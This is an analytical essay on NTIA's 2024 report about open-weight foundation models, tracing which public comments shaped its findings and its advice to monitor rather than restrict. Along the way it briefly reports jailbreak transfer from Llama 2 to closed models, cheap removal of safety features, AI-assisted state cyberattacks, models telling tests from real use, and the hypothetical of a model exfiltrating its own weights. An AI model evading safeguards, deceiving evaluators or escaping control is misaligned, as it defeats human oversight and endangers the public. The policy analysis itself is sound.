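NTIA listed influence over global standards as both a benefit and a risk of open models. It wrote that widespread use of American open models would help the United States set global norms, but also that countries with more restrictive rules might be better placed to set standards, because other governments looking for a way to regulate AI would copy existing rules. NTIA suggested that the United States might still benefit overall, but gave no evidence for this.

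The argument works only if people abroad choose American models. In 2024 NTIA could say that many American open models were more advanced than most closed models from other countries. That lead became less certain after China's DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Chinese competition strengthens one argument against restrictions, since foreign users cut off from new American models could turn to Chinese ones. But it also means that releasing weights brings influence only if the models are good enough for people to prefer them.

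Supporters of openness still appeal to the national interest, but they sometimes emphasise control at home rather than influence abroad. A letter that Microsoft (2026) published in August argues that open weights let organisations own the value they create with AI, and that this supports "American sovereignty and prosperity". The letter concedes that developers lose control of weights once they release them, but opposes a ban, partly because defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. It is advocacy and does not show that open models have made the United States more influential.

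Meta's comment is one possible source of NTIA's argument, since Meta had told the agency that wide availability of American open models served the national interest. However, NTIA does not cite Meta in this passage, and it had already asked about the national interest in its own request. The Open Technology Institute's *NTIA's Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models' Importance to America's Economy* (2024) praised the report for recognising the benefits to American geopolitical interests, but it appeared the day the report was published, so it is not evidence of what persuaded NTIA.

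The State Department, which the Commerce Department had to consult, may be a likelier source than any filer, because phrases such as "like-minded partners" are common in diplomatic writing. This is only a guess, since NTIA's staff could have written the passage without help. The four tests give no good reason to credit any particular comment.

### Free speech

Chilson and Whitehair said NTIA had not specifically asked about the First Amendment, but told the agency that its report should cover the subject anyway. They compared restrictions on AI models with the "Crypto Wars" of the 1990s, when the US government treated encryption software as a munition and tightly restricted its export. President Clinton took commercial encryption off the munitions list in 1996, after legal challenges and after strong encryption had become widely available abroad.

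In one of those challenges, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, a federal district court in California held in 1996 that source code is protected expression. Source code is the version of a program that people write and read. A computer runs object code, which is source code converted into machine instructions. The court said object code could be speech too, and compared it to a player piano roll, which instructs an instrument rather than a musician but still contains music.

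Chilson and Whitehair based their case for protecting weights on this comparison with object code. Weights are functional, but so are recipes and instruction manuals, which the First Amendment protects. Chilson and Whitehair thought that publishers had speech interests, and so did sites such as GitHub, companies that run the models, app developers and users.

The comparison with object code is the most doubtful step. Programmers write source code and can learn from reading it, whereas a model's weights come out of training as billions of numbers that people can barely interpret. *Bernstein* was about publishing source code, so the court's remarks about object code carry less authority than its main holding. A district court's decision also does not bind other courts. Even if weights are speech, the government may still be able to justify some restrictions on them.

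NTIA listed several filers in note 235, and their confidence varied. CDT discussed the issue over eight pages. Mozilla pointed out that courts had treated source code as expressive, but said only that "a similar argument could be made" about weights. The law scholar G.S. Hans predicted that AI companies might use *Bernstein* to challenge export restrictions, a prediction that does not itself endorse their argument. On the other side, NTIA cited Alan Rozenshtein, who argued in *Lawfare* a week after the comment deadline that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute model weights.

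NTIA did not decide whether the First Amendment would protect the sharing of weights. In its case against restrictions, it reported that "some commenters" believed so. Later it wrote, citing CDT, that any restriction would need legal and constitutional analysis, and it said the government should consult First Amendment scholars among other experts. It also suggested, without naming a source, that a rule based on what a model can do, such as evade human control, would face fewer legal challenges than one based on expressive activity.

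On the four tests, the evidence that filers influenced NTIA is stronger for the First Amendment argument than for anything on competition or research. At least one filer explicitly asked NTIA to cover the subject, the request for comment had not raised it, experts disagreed about it, and NTIA cited filers both in describing the argument and in making recommendations. The main alternative explanation is that government lawyers considering a ban on publishing something would have thought of the First Amendment anyway.

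Suppose NTIA had a 60 percent chance of covering the issue without any comments, and was certain to cover it if a comment persuaded the agency. The match would then be about 1.67 times as likely (1 ÷ 0.6) if a comment had persuaded the agency as if none had. Someone who thought persuasion was 50 percent likely should raise that to about 63 percent, compared with 51 percent in the earlier example about marginal risk. The 60 percent is only a guess, but it would have to be much higher for the comments on free speech to be as uninformative as those on marginal risk.

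However, an argument could influence the report's contents without influencing its advice. NTIA justified its decision against immediate restrictions by citing the lack of evidence about marginal risk, and it could have reached the same decision if no filer had mentioned the First Amendment.

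## What happened to the arguments for restriction

NTIA's report also covered the arguments for restricting open weights. NTIA discussed weapons, cyberattacks, foreign adversaries and sexual abuse imagery at some length, and found that open models had already worsened the problem of abuse imagery. It still recommended no restriction for the time being. The executive order's definition had already named weapons, cyberattacks and the evasion of human control, so filers did not need to tell NTIA that most of these risks existed. They could still hope to change how seriously NTIA took each risk and what it proposed.

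### The published case for caution

The main published case came from Seger and colleagues, a group led from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. They began with ordinary software, where publishing the code has usually helped defenders more than attackers. They expected this balance to tilt towards attackers as AI models became more capable, for four reasons:

- Users can disable an open model's safeguards, and may be able to add dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it.
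- Attackers can learn about weaknesses that they would not easily have discovered otherwise.
- Finding a model's flaws takes a lot of time and money, and there is often no simple fix.
- A developer cannot make everyone who downloaded the old version install the repaired one.

Seger and colleagues wrote that the capabilities of 2023 models arguably fell short of the critical threshold for the most extreme risks, and they did not claim that those models were too dangerous to release. They and NTIA largely agreed about existing models but differed about what to do before the next ones arrived. Seger and colleagues wanted developers and governments to recognise in advance that some models would be too risky to open, at least initially. They wanted a risk assessment before each release that considered how someone might modify the model. When the stakes were high enough, they wanted governments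 to enforce safety measures through liability, licensing or fines.

NTIA used the paper mostly for details, one of which complicates the agency's main test, the extra risk that openness adds. Seger and colleagues reported that a jailbreak discovered on Meta's open Llama 2 also worked on the closed models GPT-4 and Claude. Open release can therefore make closed models less safe, and simply subtracting the risk of closed models from the risk of open ones misses this effect. NTIA mentioned the finding but did not pursue it. In its summary, NTIA asked whether open weights help cyberattackers more than they help research on defence, which is close to the paper's central question, and concluded that it was too early to tell.

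### Weapons

NTIA's main experimental evidence on weapons came from RAND. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) tested whether the language models of summer 2023 helped people plan a biological attack more than the internet alone did. Twelve teams of three researchers played the attackers in four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, while two others also had one of two language models, LLM A or LLM B. Each team member could spend up to 80 hours over seven weeks.

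Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, then scored the written plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The researchers combined the biological and operational scores using a geometric mean, so that a high operational score could not make up for a very low biological one.

| Access | Average score | Difference from internet only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 3.52 | | |
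| Internet and LLM A | 3.64 | +0.12 | 0.87 |
| Internet and LLM B | 2.96 | −0.56 | 0.25 |
| Both models combined | 3.30 | −0.22 | 0.64 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. A p-value of 0.64 means that if the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this big about 64 percent of the time. No plan reached the "satisfactory" range. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models could not usefully help plan such an attack.

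The experiment was small, with four plans on one side of the comparison and eight on the other. The published figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 1.2 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better. The study is therefore decent evidence against a large effect, but it could easily have missed a modest one. The makeup of the team also seemed to matter more than access to a model. An extra team of people skilled at jailbreaking got the highest score, which Mouton and colleagues attributed to the team's own reading rather than to the model. However, only four experts marked that team's plan, and they did so without the group discussion that lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average.

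The bigger problem for NTIA's purposes was that the study did not compare open models with closed ones. LLM A refused to answer many detailed questions, and its teams went back to searching the web. A user with the weights can remove refusals, so LLM A's score may reflect its safeguards as much as its knowledge. But LLM B answered much more freely and its teams did no better, which suggests that refusals were not the only thing limiting the models.

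Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* nine days before the comment deadline, warned against treating the RAND study and another recent experiment as conclusive, and thought they were more useful for designing better research. The RAND study itself advised monitoring future models. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (2024), a commentary in *Nature* whose authors included two RAND researchers, urged governments to decide faster which risks mattered most and how to test for them.

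NTIA relied heavily on the study, citing it in three of the ten notes in the discussion of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and in one more just before that discussion. Most of these citations are careful. NTIA cites the study when it says that the comparison between open models, closed models and search engines "remains unclear", and when it says that earlier evaluations may not cover every model.

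NTIA was less careful in its strongest claim on the subject, that no current model, open or closed, gave more help with these weapons than the internet did. The attached note has no supporting evidence, only a "counterpoint", Google's protein-prediction system AlphaFold. The RAND study would have been the obvious source, but it covered two models, one kind of weapon and only the planning stage, so it could not have supported such a broad claim by itself.

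The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told NTIA that when weights are public, a developer's decision to leave a dangerous ability out of a model "is far from final", an argument that the RAND study did not address. The center's example was Evo, an AI model trained on genetic data rather than ordinary text. The center wrote that somebody had fine-tuned Evo on data about a class of viruses that infect humans less than a month after its release, but did not say that the result was dangerous.

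Leaving hazardous material out of the training data is more robust than teaching a model to refuse, but someone with the weights may still be able to add the missing knowledge. This is a stronger argument for restriction than the usual one about refusals.

Evo has about 7 billion parameters, so it falls outside the definition of a dual-use foundation model. But NTIA wrote that sufficiently capable biological design tools "of any scale" belonged in the discussion, and it named Evo as a model that met most of the other requirements. The Hopkins comment probably influenced this decision. The center had asked NTIA to take such tools seriously, NTIA quoted its comment on Evo, and the exception departs from the order's definition. If NTIA had a 50 percent chance of making the exception without being persuaded, the match is twice as likely with persuasion as without it, which would raise even odds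 of influence to about 67 percent. The 50 percent is a guess, and NTIA also cited the Evo developers' own announcement, so its staff may have found the model themselves. The exception did not lead to a restriction, and the center had not requested one at the time.

NTIA's reassurance about weapons soon became less convincing. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on its closed model Claude Opus 4, saying it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. Being unable to rule this out is weaker than showing that the model would help. But NTIA had expected open models to match closed ones within months or years, so a warning about a closed model was the kind of signal NTIA wanted the government to watch for.

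Some of the missing research also appeared. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it fine-tuned them to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It reported that they still fell short of its closed model o3, and that they might add slightly to the biological capabilities of existing open models. OpenAI was judging its own product, but this was much closer to a test of marginal risk than anything NTIA could cite in 2024. Such testing also let a developer look for dangers before giving up control of the weights.

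### Cyberattacks

In discussing cyberattacks, NTIA relied most on a January 2024 assessment by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The centre expected that finding and exploiting software flaws would still require human expertise in the near term, so any limited help from AI would mainly benefit attackers who were already capable. It also saw a "realistic possibility" that shortages of skill, time and money would matter less as better models spread.

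NTIA drew on the assessment to suggest that attackers would gain most in the near term from phishing and other ways of tricking people. It argued that attackers already had plenty of free tools, and that foundation models might continue an existing trend rather than change the field drastically. The passages it quotes from the assessment do not separate open models from closed ones, so, as with the RAND study, NTIA was using evidence about the effects of AI in general to judge the effects of openness.

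Its evidence on open models in particular was thin, and it described some of that evidence inconsistently. In the main text, Llama 2 "may have helped" attackers steal employees' login details, but in an endnote on the same incident, it "has already helped" them. NTIA also reported experiments in which some closed models hacked websites without human feedback, which fits poorly with the British view that human experts would remain necessary.

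Releasing weights clearly did weaken safeguards. NTIA cited researchers who had removed an open model's safety features for less than $200. This shows that safeguards on released weights offer little protection against a determined person, but not how much harm the model can do without them.

The notes in NTIA's discussion of cyberattack risks cite only one public comment, from the federal government's own cybersecurity agency, so they show no sign that outside commenters influenced this part of the argument.

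The British forecast explicitly covered the near term, and by late 2025 cyberattacks needed much less human expertise. That November, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool, Claude Code, in attacks on about thirty organisations, a few of which succeeded. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. The group was presumably capable already, as the British centre had predicted, but AI could replace much more skilled labour than the 2024 assessment implied.

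### Foreign adversaries

NTIA set out at length the argument that open American weights give rival states free access to capabilities that American export controls on advanced chips are meant to make expensive. A country that can download a good model does not need to train one and can spend the money on something else, including military uses, and the developer has no way of finding out.

The Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank, told NTIA that leading Chinese labs had used the architecture and training process of Meta's Llama models to train their own models, which performed about as well. NTIA repeated the example but wrote only "leading labs" in the text, and identified them as Chinese only in an endnote.

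The example is better evidence that openness in general spreads know-how than it is for restricting weights. A company can describe a model's architecture and training process in a technical paper without releasing any weights, so a rule that covered only weights might not have stopped the Chinese labs from copying Llama. To stop know-how from spreading this way, the government would have to restrict the publication of research, a much more drastic step.

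OpenAI's comment described state-linked hackers it had disrupted. In its report, NTIA used this example against the case for restriction. It pointed out that the hackers had used closed models, which suggests that adversaries may do so even when open ones are available.

Both points are true, but NTIA's does not answer OpenAI's. OpenAI argued that a developer can catch and remove users of a closed model, and that holds even if closed models attract more attackers. NTIA also did not mention that the evidence is one-sided. OpenAI can see hackers who use its own service, but nobody can count those who run Llama on their own machines. The records would therefore show many attackers caught using closed models even if most attackers preferred open ones.

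The case Anthropic reported in November 2025 again supports both sides. A well-resourced state group chose a closed American model even though good open ones were available, and Anthropic noticed and banned the accounts. It did so after the attacks had begun, so its monitoring limited the damage but didn't prevent it.

NTIA concluded that nobody knew how much open American models helped rival states' military research. The case for restriction weakened further after DeepSeek released R1, because Chinese developers then had a strong open model of their own and withholding American weights would have denied them much less.

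### Abuse imagery and the size threshold

Sexual abuse imagery was the one area where NTIA clearly found that open models had increased marginal risk. Stanford University research supported Thorn's account of how offenders were already using open models. A June 2023 study found that synthetic abuse imagery had previously consisted mostly of unrealistic material such as cartoons, and a later one found known abuse images in the training data of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. NTIA added that the volume of new material could overwhelm online platforms' staff and the police.

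(Thorn and Stanford were not entirely separate witnesses. One of the three authors of the June 2023 study worked at Thorn. NTIA cited other research as well, including a report by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such images, so the finding does not depend on them.)

The models responsible, discussed under marginal risk, were far below the cut-off of 10 billion parameters, and NTIA used this as a reason against restrictions.

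Parameter counts are useful as a legal threshold because anyone can check them, but NTIA gave reasons why they are a poor measure of danger. Image and video models can perform very well with far fewer parameters than language models need. Training methods also improve, so models of a given size become more capable every year. NTIA's example was Llama 3 8B, which outperformed Llama 2 70B with less than an eighth as many parameters and was released only nine months later. A rule based on the order's definition would have covered only the weaker model.

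NTIA pointed out that if small models become more capable, the government might want to lower the threshold to cover more of them. But if many people can train such models, a rule covering them all may be impossible to enforce, which is a reason to raise the threshold instead. NTIA suggested also considering other features, such as the training data, the tasks a model can perform and how many people use it.

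The web edition of NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* calls the exclusion of many highly capable open models a limitation, and gives such limitations as a reason for recommending monitoring. NTIA could instead have told the President that the definition was wrong and that the harm it had documented needed its own policy. It partly did this by suggesting better content moderation and support for victims. It could not rewrite the order, but it had already set the threshold aside when considering biological tools, so it was free to do the same for image generators.

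Even so, restricting future weights would have done little about this harm, because people already had the models on their computers. Congress later regulated the distribution of intimate images, but not model weights, through the Take It Down Act. The law, signed in May 2025, made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

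The size threshold fared worse. Alongside R1, DeepSeek released a set of much smaller open models and reported that the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on mathematics benchmarks. That result doesn't show that the model could help design weapons, but a definition that excludes such a model leaves out significant capabilities.

### Loss of human control

NTIA's public safety section discusses two of the executive order's three examples of dangerous tasks, weapons and cyberattacks. The report discusses the third, evading human control or oversight, in any depth only in note 7, which is attached to the glossary. It mentions the subject briefly in a few other places, including a statement that misuse could make it harder for humans to control highly capable systems.

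In note 7, NTIA called the risk "as-yet speculative". It reasoned that to pose it, an AI system would need abilities beyond those of any known system, and broader permissions and resources than people then gave such systems. AI agents, which take actions as well as producing text, could not yet carry out complex or open-ended tasks by themselves. NTIA quoted an article saying that agents did well in *Minecraft* but were mostly too unreliable for real use. It concluded that it could not yet "meaningfully discuss these risks in greater depth".

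The note does contain the beginnings of an argument about openness. NTIA observed that people with the weights can remove superficial safeguards and run a model with more permissions than its developer intended. This matters because the developer of a closed model can limit what an agent is allowed to do and can switch it off, whereas nobody can switch off every copy of an open model. Seger and colleagues had raised the related possibility that a future model might copy its own weights out of its developer's control, though they too called it more speculative than the other risks. A model with public weights would not need to do this, because its weights are already outside the developer's control.

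NTIA did not quote any filer on loss of control. It cited the Future of Life Institute on the definition of openness, and the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, on how far open models lagged behind closed ones. NTIA may have considered what such groups said about control, but the notes contain no evidence that their comments changed its view.

Note 7 was a reasonable description of agents in July 2024, but a poor basis for setting the subject aside, since the report was meant to advise on future releases as well as existing ones. In March 2025 the research organisation METR found that the length of software tasks AI agents could complete with a 50% success rate had been doubling about every seven months for six years. Agents now do long pieces of work on their own, so the note's premise no longer holds. Frontier models also increasingly distinguish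 tests from real use, which makes it harder to establish before release that a model will stay under control.

### What became of the remedies

People who worried about open weights had suggested several restrictions short of a ban. NTIA described most of these fairly and left them as options for later.

NTIA listed **structured access** among the measures the government could take once risks had crossed its thresholds, but did not recommend requiring it for any existing model.

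Anthony Barrett had proposed staged release, in which a developer starts with a small group of users and widens access as it learns what goes wrong. NTIA wrote that the government could require this, but it listed the idea among the restrictions on weights and rejected them all for the time being.

NTIA used "licensing" to mean several things. One was the licence that a developer attaches to a model, which may forbid harmful uses but is hard to enforce. A government agency could require developers to get these terms approved before release. NTIA also considered licences for firms that receive weights, and a requirement to get government permission before releasing certain models. It endorsed none of these measures for immediate use, and wrote that restricting access would impose substantial burdens on the people who build and use open models.

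NTIA's treatment of staged release is hard to defend. NTIA objected to a ban mainly because the government would lose the evidence it needed to judge the risks. Staged release produces such evidence, because people use the model while the developer can still withdraw it. It also has drawbacks, especially for a university lab that cannot afford to run a model for outside users for months. But NTIA never weighed those drawbacks against the benefit of finding a problem before the release became irreversible.

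NTIA did recommend some caution. It advised the government to set criteria for which dual-use models should be tested before anyone makes their weights widely available, and to publish the results as far as possible. Unlike the restrictions, this testing did not depend on the risks first crossing a threshold. Seger and colleagues had called for similar risk assessments, but NTIA did not cite them in this recommendation. It also did not say what should happen to a model that did badly.

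### Evidence, allies or the test

NTIA attributed the lack of restrictions to missing evidence, which explains the outcome well for weapons. The main experiment had found no effect, and even the Johns Hopkins center, which called the risks grave, knew of no published study of how much biological tools could help. The explanation works much less well for abuse imagery, where NTIA accepted evidence of real harm from several sources and the argument still did not lead to a restriction. More research would not have helped, because the models were too small to fall within the definition and too widely copied for a restriction to reach them.

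Strong measures also had few supporters. None of the filers NTIA quoted wanted an immediate general ban, and OpenAI, which might have gained commercially from one, told NTIA that catastrophic risks were uncertain. Staged, structured or conditional access had more support. Barrett, RAND, the Transformative Futures Institute and The Future Society all saw merit in some form of it, but they filed separately and described different schemes, while supporters of openness had a joint letter and a widely shared paper. An official looking for a consensus would have found one much more easily on marginal risk than on any particular safeguard.

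The choice of test most weakened arguments about future models, especially the argument about loss of control, because nobody can measure those models' added risk in advance. NTIA set that argument aside because current systems could not escape human control, but by the time a system can, its weights may already be public.

A different test would probably not have produced a ban in July 2024, when even Seger and colleagues thought existing models arguably did not pose the most extreme risks. But it might have led NTIA to take staged release more seriously, because Seger and colleagues asked whether safer forms of access could provide the same benefits.

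## Where the advice to monitor came from

NTIA put off every restriction it considered and advised the government to monitor open-weight models instead. It is hard to say who proposed this, because NTIA cited few comments in favour of monitoring and had already published some of the main components itself.

### The three approaches

NTIA set out the pros and cons of restricting weights, monitoring models, and accepting or promoting openness.

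Restrictions could mean a ban on publishing some weights, export controls, or licences for firms that receive them. NTIA thought restrictions might keep models trained on biological data away from people who wanted weapons, and deny rival states a head start. But it expected restrictions to make advanced models harder to study, and warned that other countries might release similar models anyway. It acknowledged that restricting a few classes of model would do less harm than broad restrictions.

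Openness could mean leaving developers alone or helping them, for instance with subsidies or government purchasing rules. It would burden developers least and might help universities win back some of the research that has moved to private companies. NTIA mainly objected that the government would be less able to understand new risks or prepare for them.

Monitoring would give the government time to hire staff and learn, and let it respond to specific risks while people kept using open models. NTIA acknowledged that monitoring would need a lot of public money and that reporting duties could heavily burden small companies. If done badly, monitoring could be "a drain on government expenditures" that did little to reduce the risks.

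NTIA also argued that monitoring "preserves the option" to restrict some weights later. That holds only for models nobody has released yet.

Some of this reasoning came from research on planning under deep uncertainty, which NTIA cited in a chapter on future risks. One of its sources was a 2013 article by Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues on "dynamic adaptive policy pathways". Planners who use this method list possible actions in advance, watch for signs that the current policy will stop working, and then switch. NTIA's recommendation has much the same structure:

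- **Collect evidence.** The government should encourage audits of some closed models, and require them where appropriate, because closed models give early warning of what open ones will be able to do. It should set criteria for testing models before their weights come out, and pay for research. It should also keep a portfolio of risks, including unlikely ones, with indicators, thresholds and possible responses for each.
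- **Evaluate the evidence.** This means tracking how far open models trail closed ones, and hiring social scientists and lawyers as well as engineers. NTIA also wanted a definition of a risky model that relied on more than size.
- **Act on the results.** Once the indicators crossed their thresholds, the government should consider restricting access to models or doing something else, such as controlling physical materials or improving email filters.

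NTIA also said the government should support open models, possibly with subsidies, so its advice included part of the openness option. NTIA mentioned timelines for re-evaluation in its summary of the planning methods, but its recommendations set no date for re-evaluating.

### Who had asked for monitoring

The discussion of the three approaches has 34 endnotes, 227 to 260, and 16 of them cite comments. Seven of these concern restrictions, five openness and four monitoring. The four on monitoring cite IBM twice, and Google and the AI Policy and Governance Working Group once each. All four give only a page number, with no quotation.

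These notes also support fairly minor points. NTIA cited Google on standard tests and benchmarks, IBM on coordination between agencies and between countries, and the working group on storing research securely. It cited no filer for the view that monitoring was better than the alternatives. It twice cited its own March 2024 report on AI accountability for the claim that monitoring would give the government time to prepare.

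NTIA had already called for independent audits in its accountability report, which is also the most likely source of that part of the advice. The idea may still have come from the public, because NTIA had held a separate consultation on accountability in 2023.

The working group had also submitted a comment to that consultation, and it comes closer to NTIA's whole package than any other comment on open weights. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group's *Recommendations to the US Department of Commerce (NTIA)* (2024) has 23 signatories from both sides of the dispute, all signing in a personal capacity. They include Rishi Bommasani, a lead author of the marginal-risk paper, and Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face. The more cautious signatories include Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute.

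The group asked for compulsory disclosure by developers and for thresholds that trigger specific actions. It divided a threshold into four parts: the general quantity to measure (such as computing power), the exact metric (the number of operations), the value (10<sup>26</sup>) and the action that follows (such as disclosing information). NTIA's indicators, thresholds and prepared responses closely resemble these parts. The group also warned against relying on computing power alone and wanted the government to spell out specific threat scenarios. NTIA later made a similar recommendation, for a portfolio of risk cases.

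This is decent but not strong evidence of influence. NTIA had already asked about thresholds and about companies' frameworks for scaling up models safely in its request for comment. The group took its four-part scheme from a 2023 article by Bommasani, which NTIA could have read for itself. NTIA also did not cite the group where it recommended thresholds.

(The one note on monitoring that cites the group is odd. In the version the group published, the cited page contains its main recommendations and nothing about storage. That version also lacks a passage on marginal risk that NTIA quotes from the comment in note 30. The group may have filed a different text, or NTIA may have confused two comments.)

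The group wanted more than NTIA recommended. It called for a general bias towards openness, but also for "precautionary friction", meaning small delays and tests proportionate to a release's risk. NTIA recommended criteria for testing but no delays, and supported compulsory disclosure only where appropriate.

Several other filers wanted some part of the package. GitHub wrote that monitoring the "ecosystem" of models could help the government choose measures in proportion to risk. The Johns Hopkins center's request to have export controls ready is close to NTIA's advice to be prepared to act. Public Knowledge (2024) included a section on a "certification and testing safe harbor" for open models. (A safe harbour protects a company from some legal liability if it meets set conditions.)

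In its *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024), the Center for AI Policy wanted monitoring in the form of better methods for predicting when highly capable AI would arrive. It also wanted the government to keep the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. NTIA recommended something like the first request and left the second for later.

Supporters of openness mostly asked NTIA to leave the models alone. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a technology policy think tank, opposed restrictions, asked for an evidence-based approach, and wanted the government to defend open models abroad. The Reason Foundation's *AI model openness is a question for the market, not regulators* argued that developers should choose for themselves how open to be.

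Monitoring on its own does not appear to have been the first choice of any of these filers, but most of them could accept it. Supporters of openness avoided restrictions, and people worried about future models got a process that might lead to restrictions later. There is no sign that filers negotiated this among themselves. NTIA seems to have assembled the compromise, mostly from ideas it already had.

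### How an estimate became a "runway"

One part of the recommendation can be followed from question to comment to advice. In NTIA's *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the request for comment, the agency had asked how long open models take to match closed ones. It collected these answers in note 32:

| Filer | Estimate of the gap | Basis or reason |
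|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy | About 1.5 years | Benchmark results of the best open and closed models |
| Unlearn.AI | Six months to a year | People's ratings of how well models perform |
| Stability AI | Down from about 28 months to eight or ten | Three open models, each compared with an earlier OpenAI model |
| Databricks | Not far behind, and perhaps closing | Its view of the main open developers |
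| Meta | No general estimate possible | Too many variables |
| Hugging Face | Varies | Depends on a model's usefulness and cost |
| EleutherAI | Hard to predict reliably | Funding for open models can disappear |

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested asking the developers directly, though it conceded that they might not answer.

The gap appears to close quickly in Stability AI's figures, but the 28-month figure is doubtful. It is the time between OpenAI's GPT-2 and EleutherAI's open model GPT-J, and OpenAI had published GPT-2's full weights in November 2019, nine months after announcing the model. The eight-month figure is the time Meta's Llama 2 took to rival GPT-3.5. OpenAI had already released GPT-4 by then, and the figure is little help in estimating how long open developers would need to match GPT-4.

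Note 32 leaves out Withers (2024), who expected the gap to grow. In *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, he argued that training costs would pass $1 billion within a few years, which some open developers could not afford. Leading companies were also publishing less about how they trained their models and relying more on data that others could not get. His example was Mistral, which had released the weights of its earlier flagship models but kept its newest, Mistral Large, behind an API.

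(The Center for a New American Security published this comment as the work of its own expert. It contains the passage about Chinese labs and Llama that NTIA attributes to the center, so NTIA almost certainly listed one comment under two names, and cited 51 filers rather than 52.)

In the main text, NTIA summarized the answers in note 32 by saying that open models were likely to match leading closed ones "within months or years", a range wide enough to include every estimate in the note. In its recommendations, NTIA advised the government to keep measuring the gap, which it called the "policymaking runway". That passage has no endnotes, and the phrase does not appear in any of the answers in note 32.

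The filers supplied the numbers and disagreed with one another, but NTIA had thought of the question before they wrote. Their disagreement may have made continued measurement seem more worthwhile, though NTIA would probably have recommended tracking the gap anyway.

In October 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI used its index of general capabilities to estimate the average gap at about three months. By late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese and some months behind, though a more precise figure would be hard to justify. The gap does not seem to have widened as Withers thought it might.

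NTIA's plan leaves the government little time to act if open models quickly catch up with closed ones. Suppose an open model matches a closed model's dangerous ability after eight months. If evaluators need two months to discover the ability, the government has six months left to act. If the gap is only three months, the government has one month. NTIA's own report, which only gave advice, came out nine months after Biden ordered it.

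The government also gets no advance warning from closed models if an open model is the first to gain an ability. NTIA allowed for this possibility when it advised the government to watch for open models that were about to overtake closed ones.

### The decision grid

NTIA's appendix illustrates how the government might move from evidence to action. It uses the risk that AI lets more people make a weapon, and two indicators. One is how much training a person needs to make the weapon with a model's help, and the other is how easily that person can get the materials. Each combination has one or more possible responses:

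- **0:** do nothing.
- **1:** restrict open weights and access to closed models, for specific classes of model.
- **2:** restrict access to specific materials.
- **3:** put security controls on fine-tuning closed models through an API with certain kinds of data, such as biological data.

| Source of materials | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
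| Local shop or internet | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |
| Specialty supplier, no legal restrictions | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 2 |
| Specialty supplier, light regulation | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 0 |
| Specialty supplier, heavy regulation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

(The degrees are in relevant specialised subjects.)

Suppose a model lets someone with a master's degree make a weapon from materials that a specialty supplier sells without legal restrictions. The grid gives options 1 and 2, so the government should consider restricting either the models or the materials. If a better model later lets a hobbyist make the same weapon, option 3 becomes available too. If Congress instead heavily regulates the materials, the case of the person with a master's degree moves to the bottom row, where the response is to do nothing.

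Restricting models is a possible response in 11 of the 16 cells, but the only response in two of them. Both are in the bottom row, where an average person or a hobbyist could make the weapon even though the law already controls the materials closely. This is sensible, because tightening the rules on materials further would gain little. Restricting models never appears in the doctorate column, presumably because few people have that training and a model adds less to what they can already do.

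The grid has some weaknesses even as an illustration. It does not distinguish between dangers from open models and dangers from closed ones. Option 3 applies only to closed models, so an agency that chose it would do nothing about weights already in circulation. The grid also does not compare open models with closed ones, so it cannot show whether openness adds to the risk.

Placing a model in the right column would also be difficult. NTIA did not say what share of people with a master's degree would have to succeed, how long they could take, or how sure evaluators should be. RAND's experiment on biological attacks was too small to rule out a modest effect, so a test of that size might not show which of two adjacent columns a model belongs in.

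NTIA presented the grid as a template, not as policy. It was meant to show how decisions might work "rather than suggest specific mitigation strategies and thresholds", and NTIA wrote that an agency might decide not to recommend any of the listed options. It wanted subject-matter experts to write the actual versions.

### Reactions to the report

Supporters of openness welcomed the report when it came out on 30 July 2024, and few seemed troubled by its advice to monitor. Prem Trivedi of the Open Technology Institute called its recognition of benefits and its call for evidence "the right starting points for policymaking". Nick Garcia of Public Knowledge described the report as "a careful assessment of the unique benefits and marginal risks" of releasing weights.

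Darío Gil, IBM's director of research, told Nextgov that the report "should galvanize government focus on open innovation" and speed up investment in open-source AI. He emphasised the benefits of openness, although NTIA had cited IBM more often than any other filer when it argued for monitoring. The AI Alliance quoted the monitoring recommendation approvingly in its statement and called the report "forward-thinking".

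Public reactions that July from groups that had wanted tighter controls are hard to find. Davidson acknowledged their view in Axios' *NTIA head weighs in on the open source debate* (2024), saying that some people "feel that the risks are very high". He explained that NTIA had chosen to "monitor, but not mandate" because nobody could yet measure the marginal risk of open systems very precisely.

### What the advice committed anyone to

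Critics could object that this kind of monitoring commits no one to anything. NTIA set no numerical thresholds or budget. It mentioned some existing programmes, such as the US AI Safety Institute's planned testing of leading models, but it addressed most of its recommendations to the federal government as a whole. Even the appendix refers only to "the government agency responsible", without naming one.

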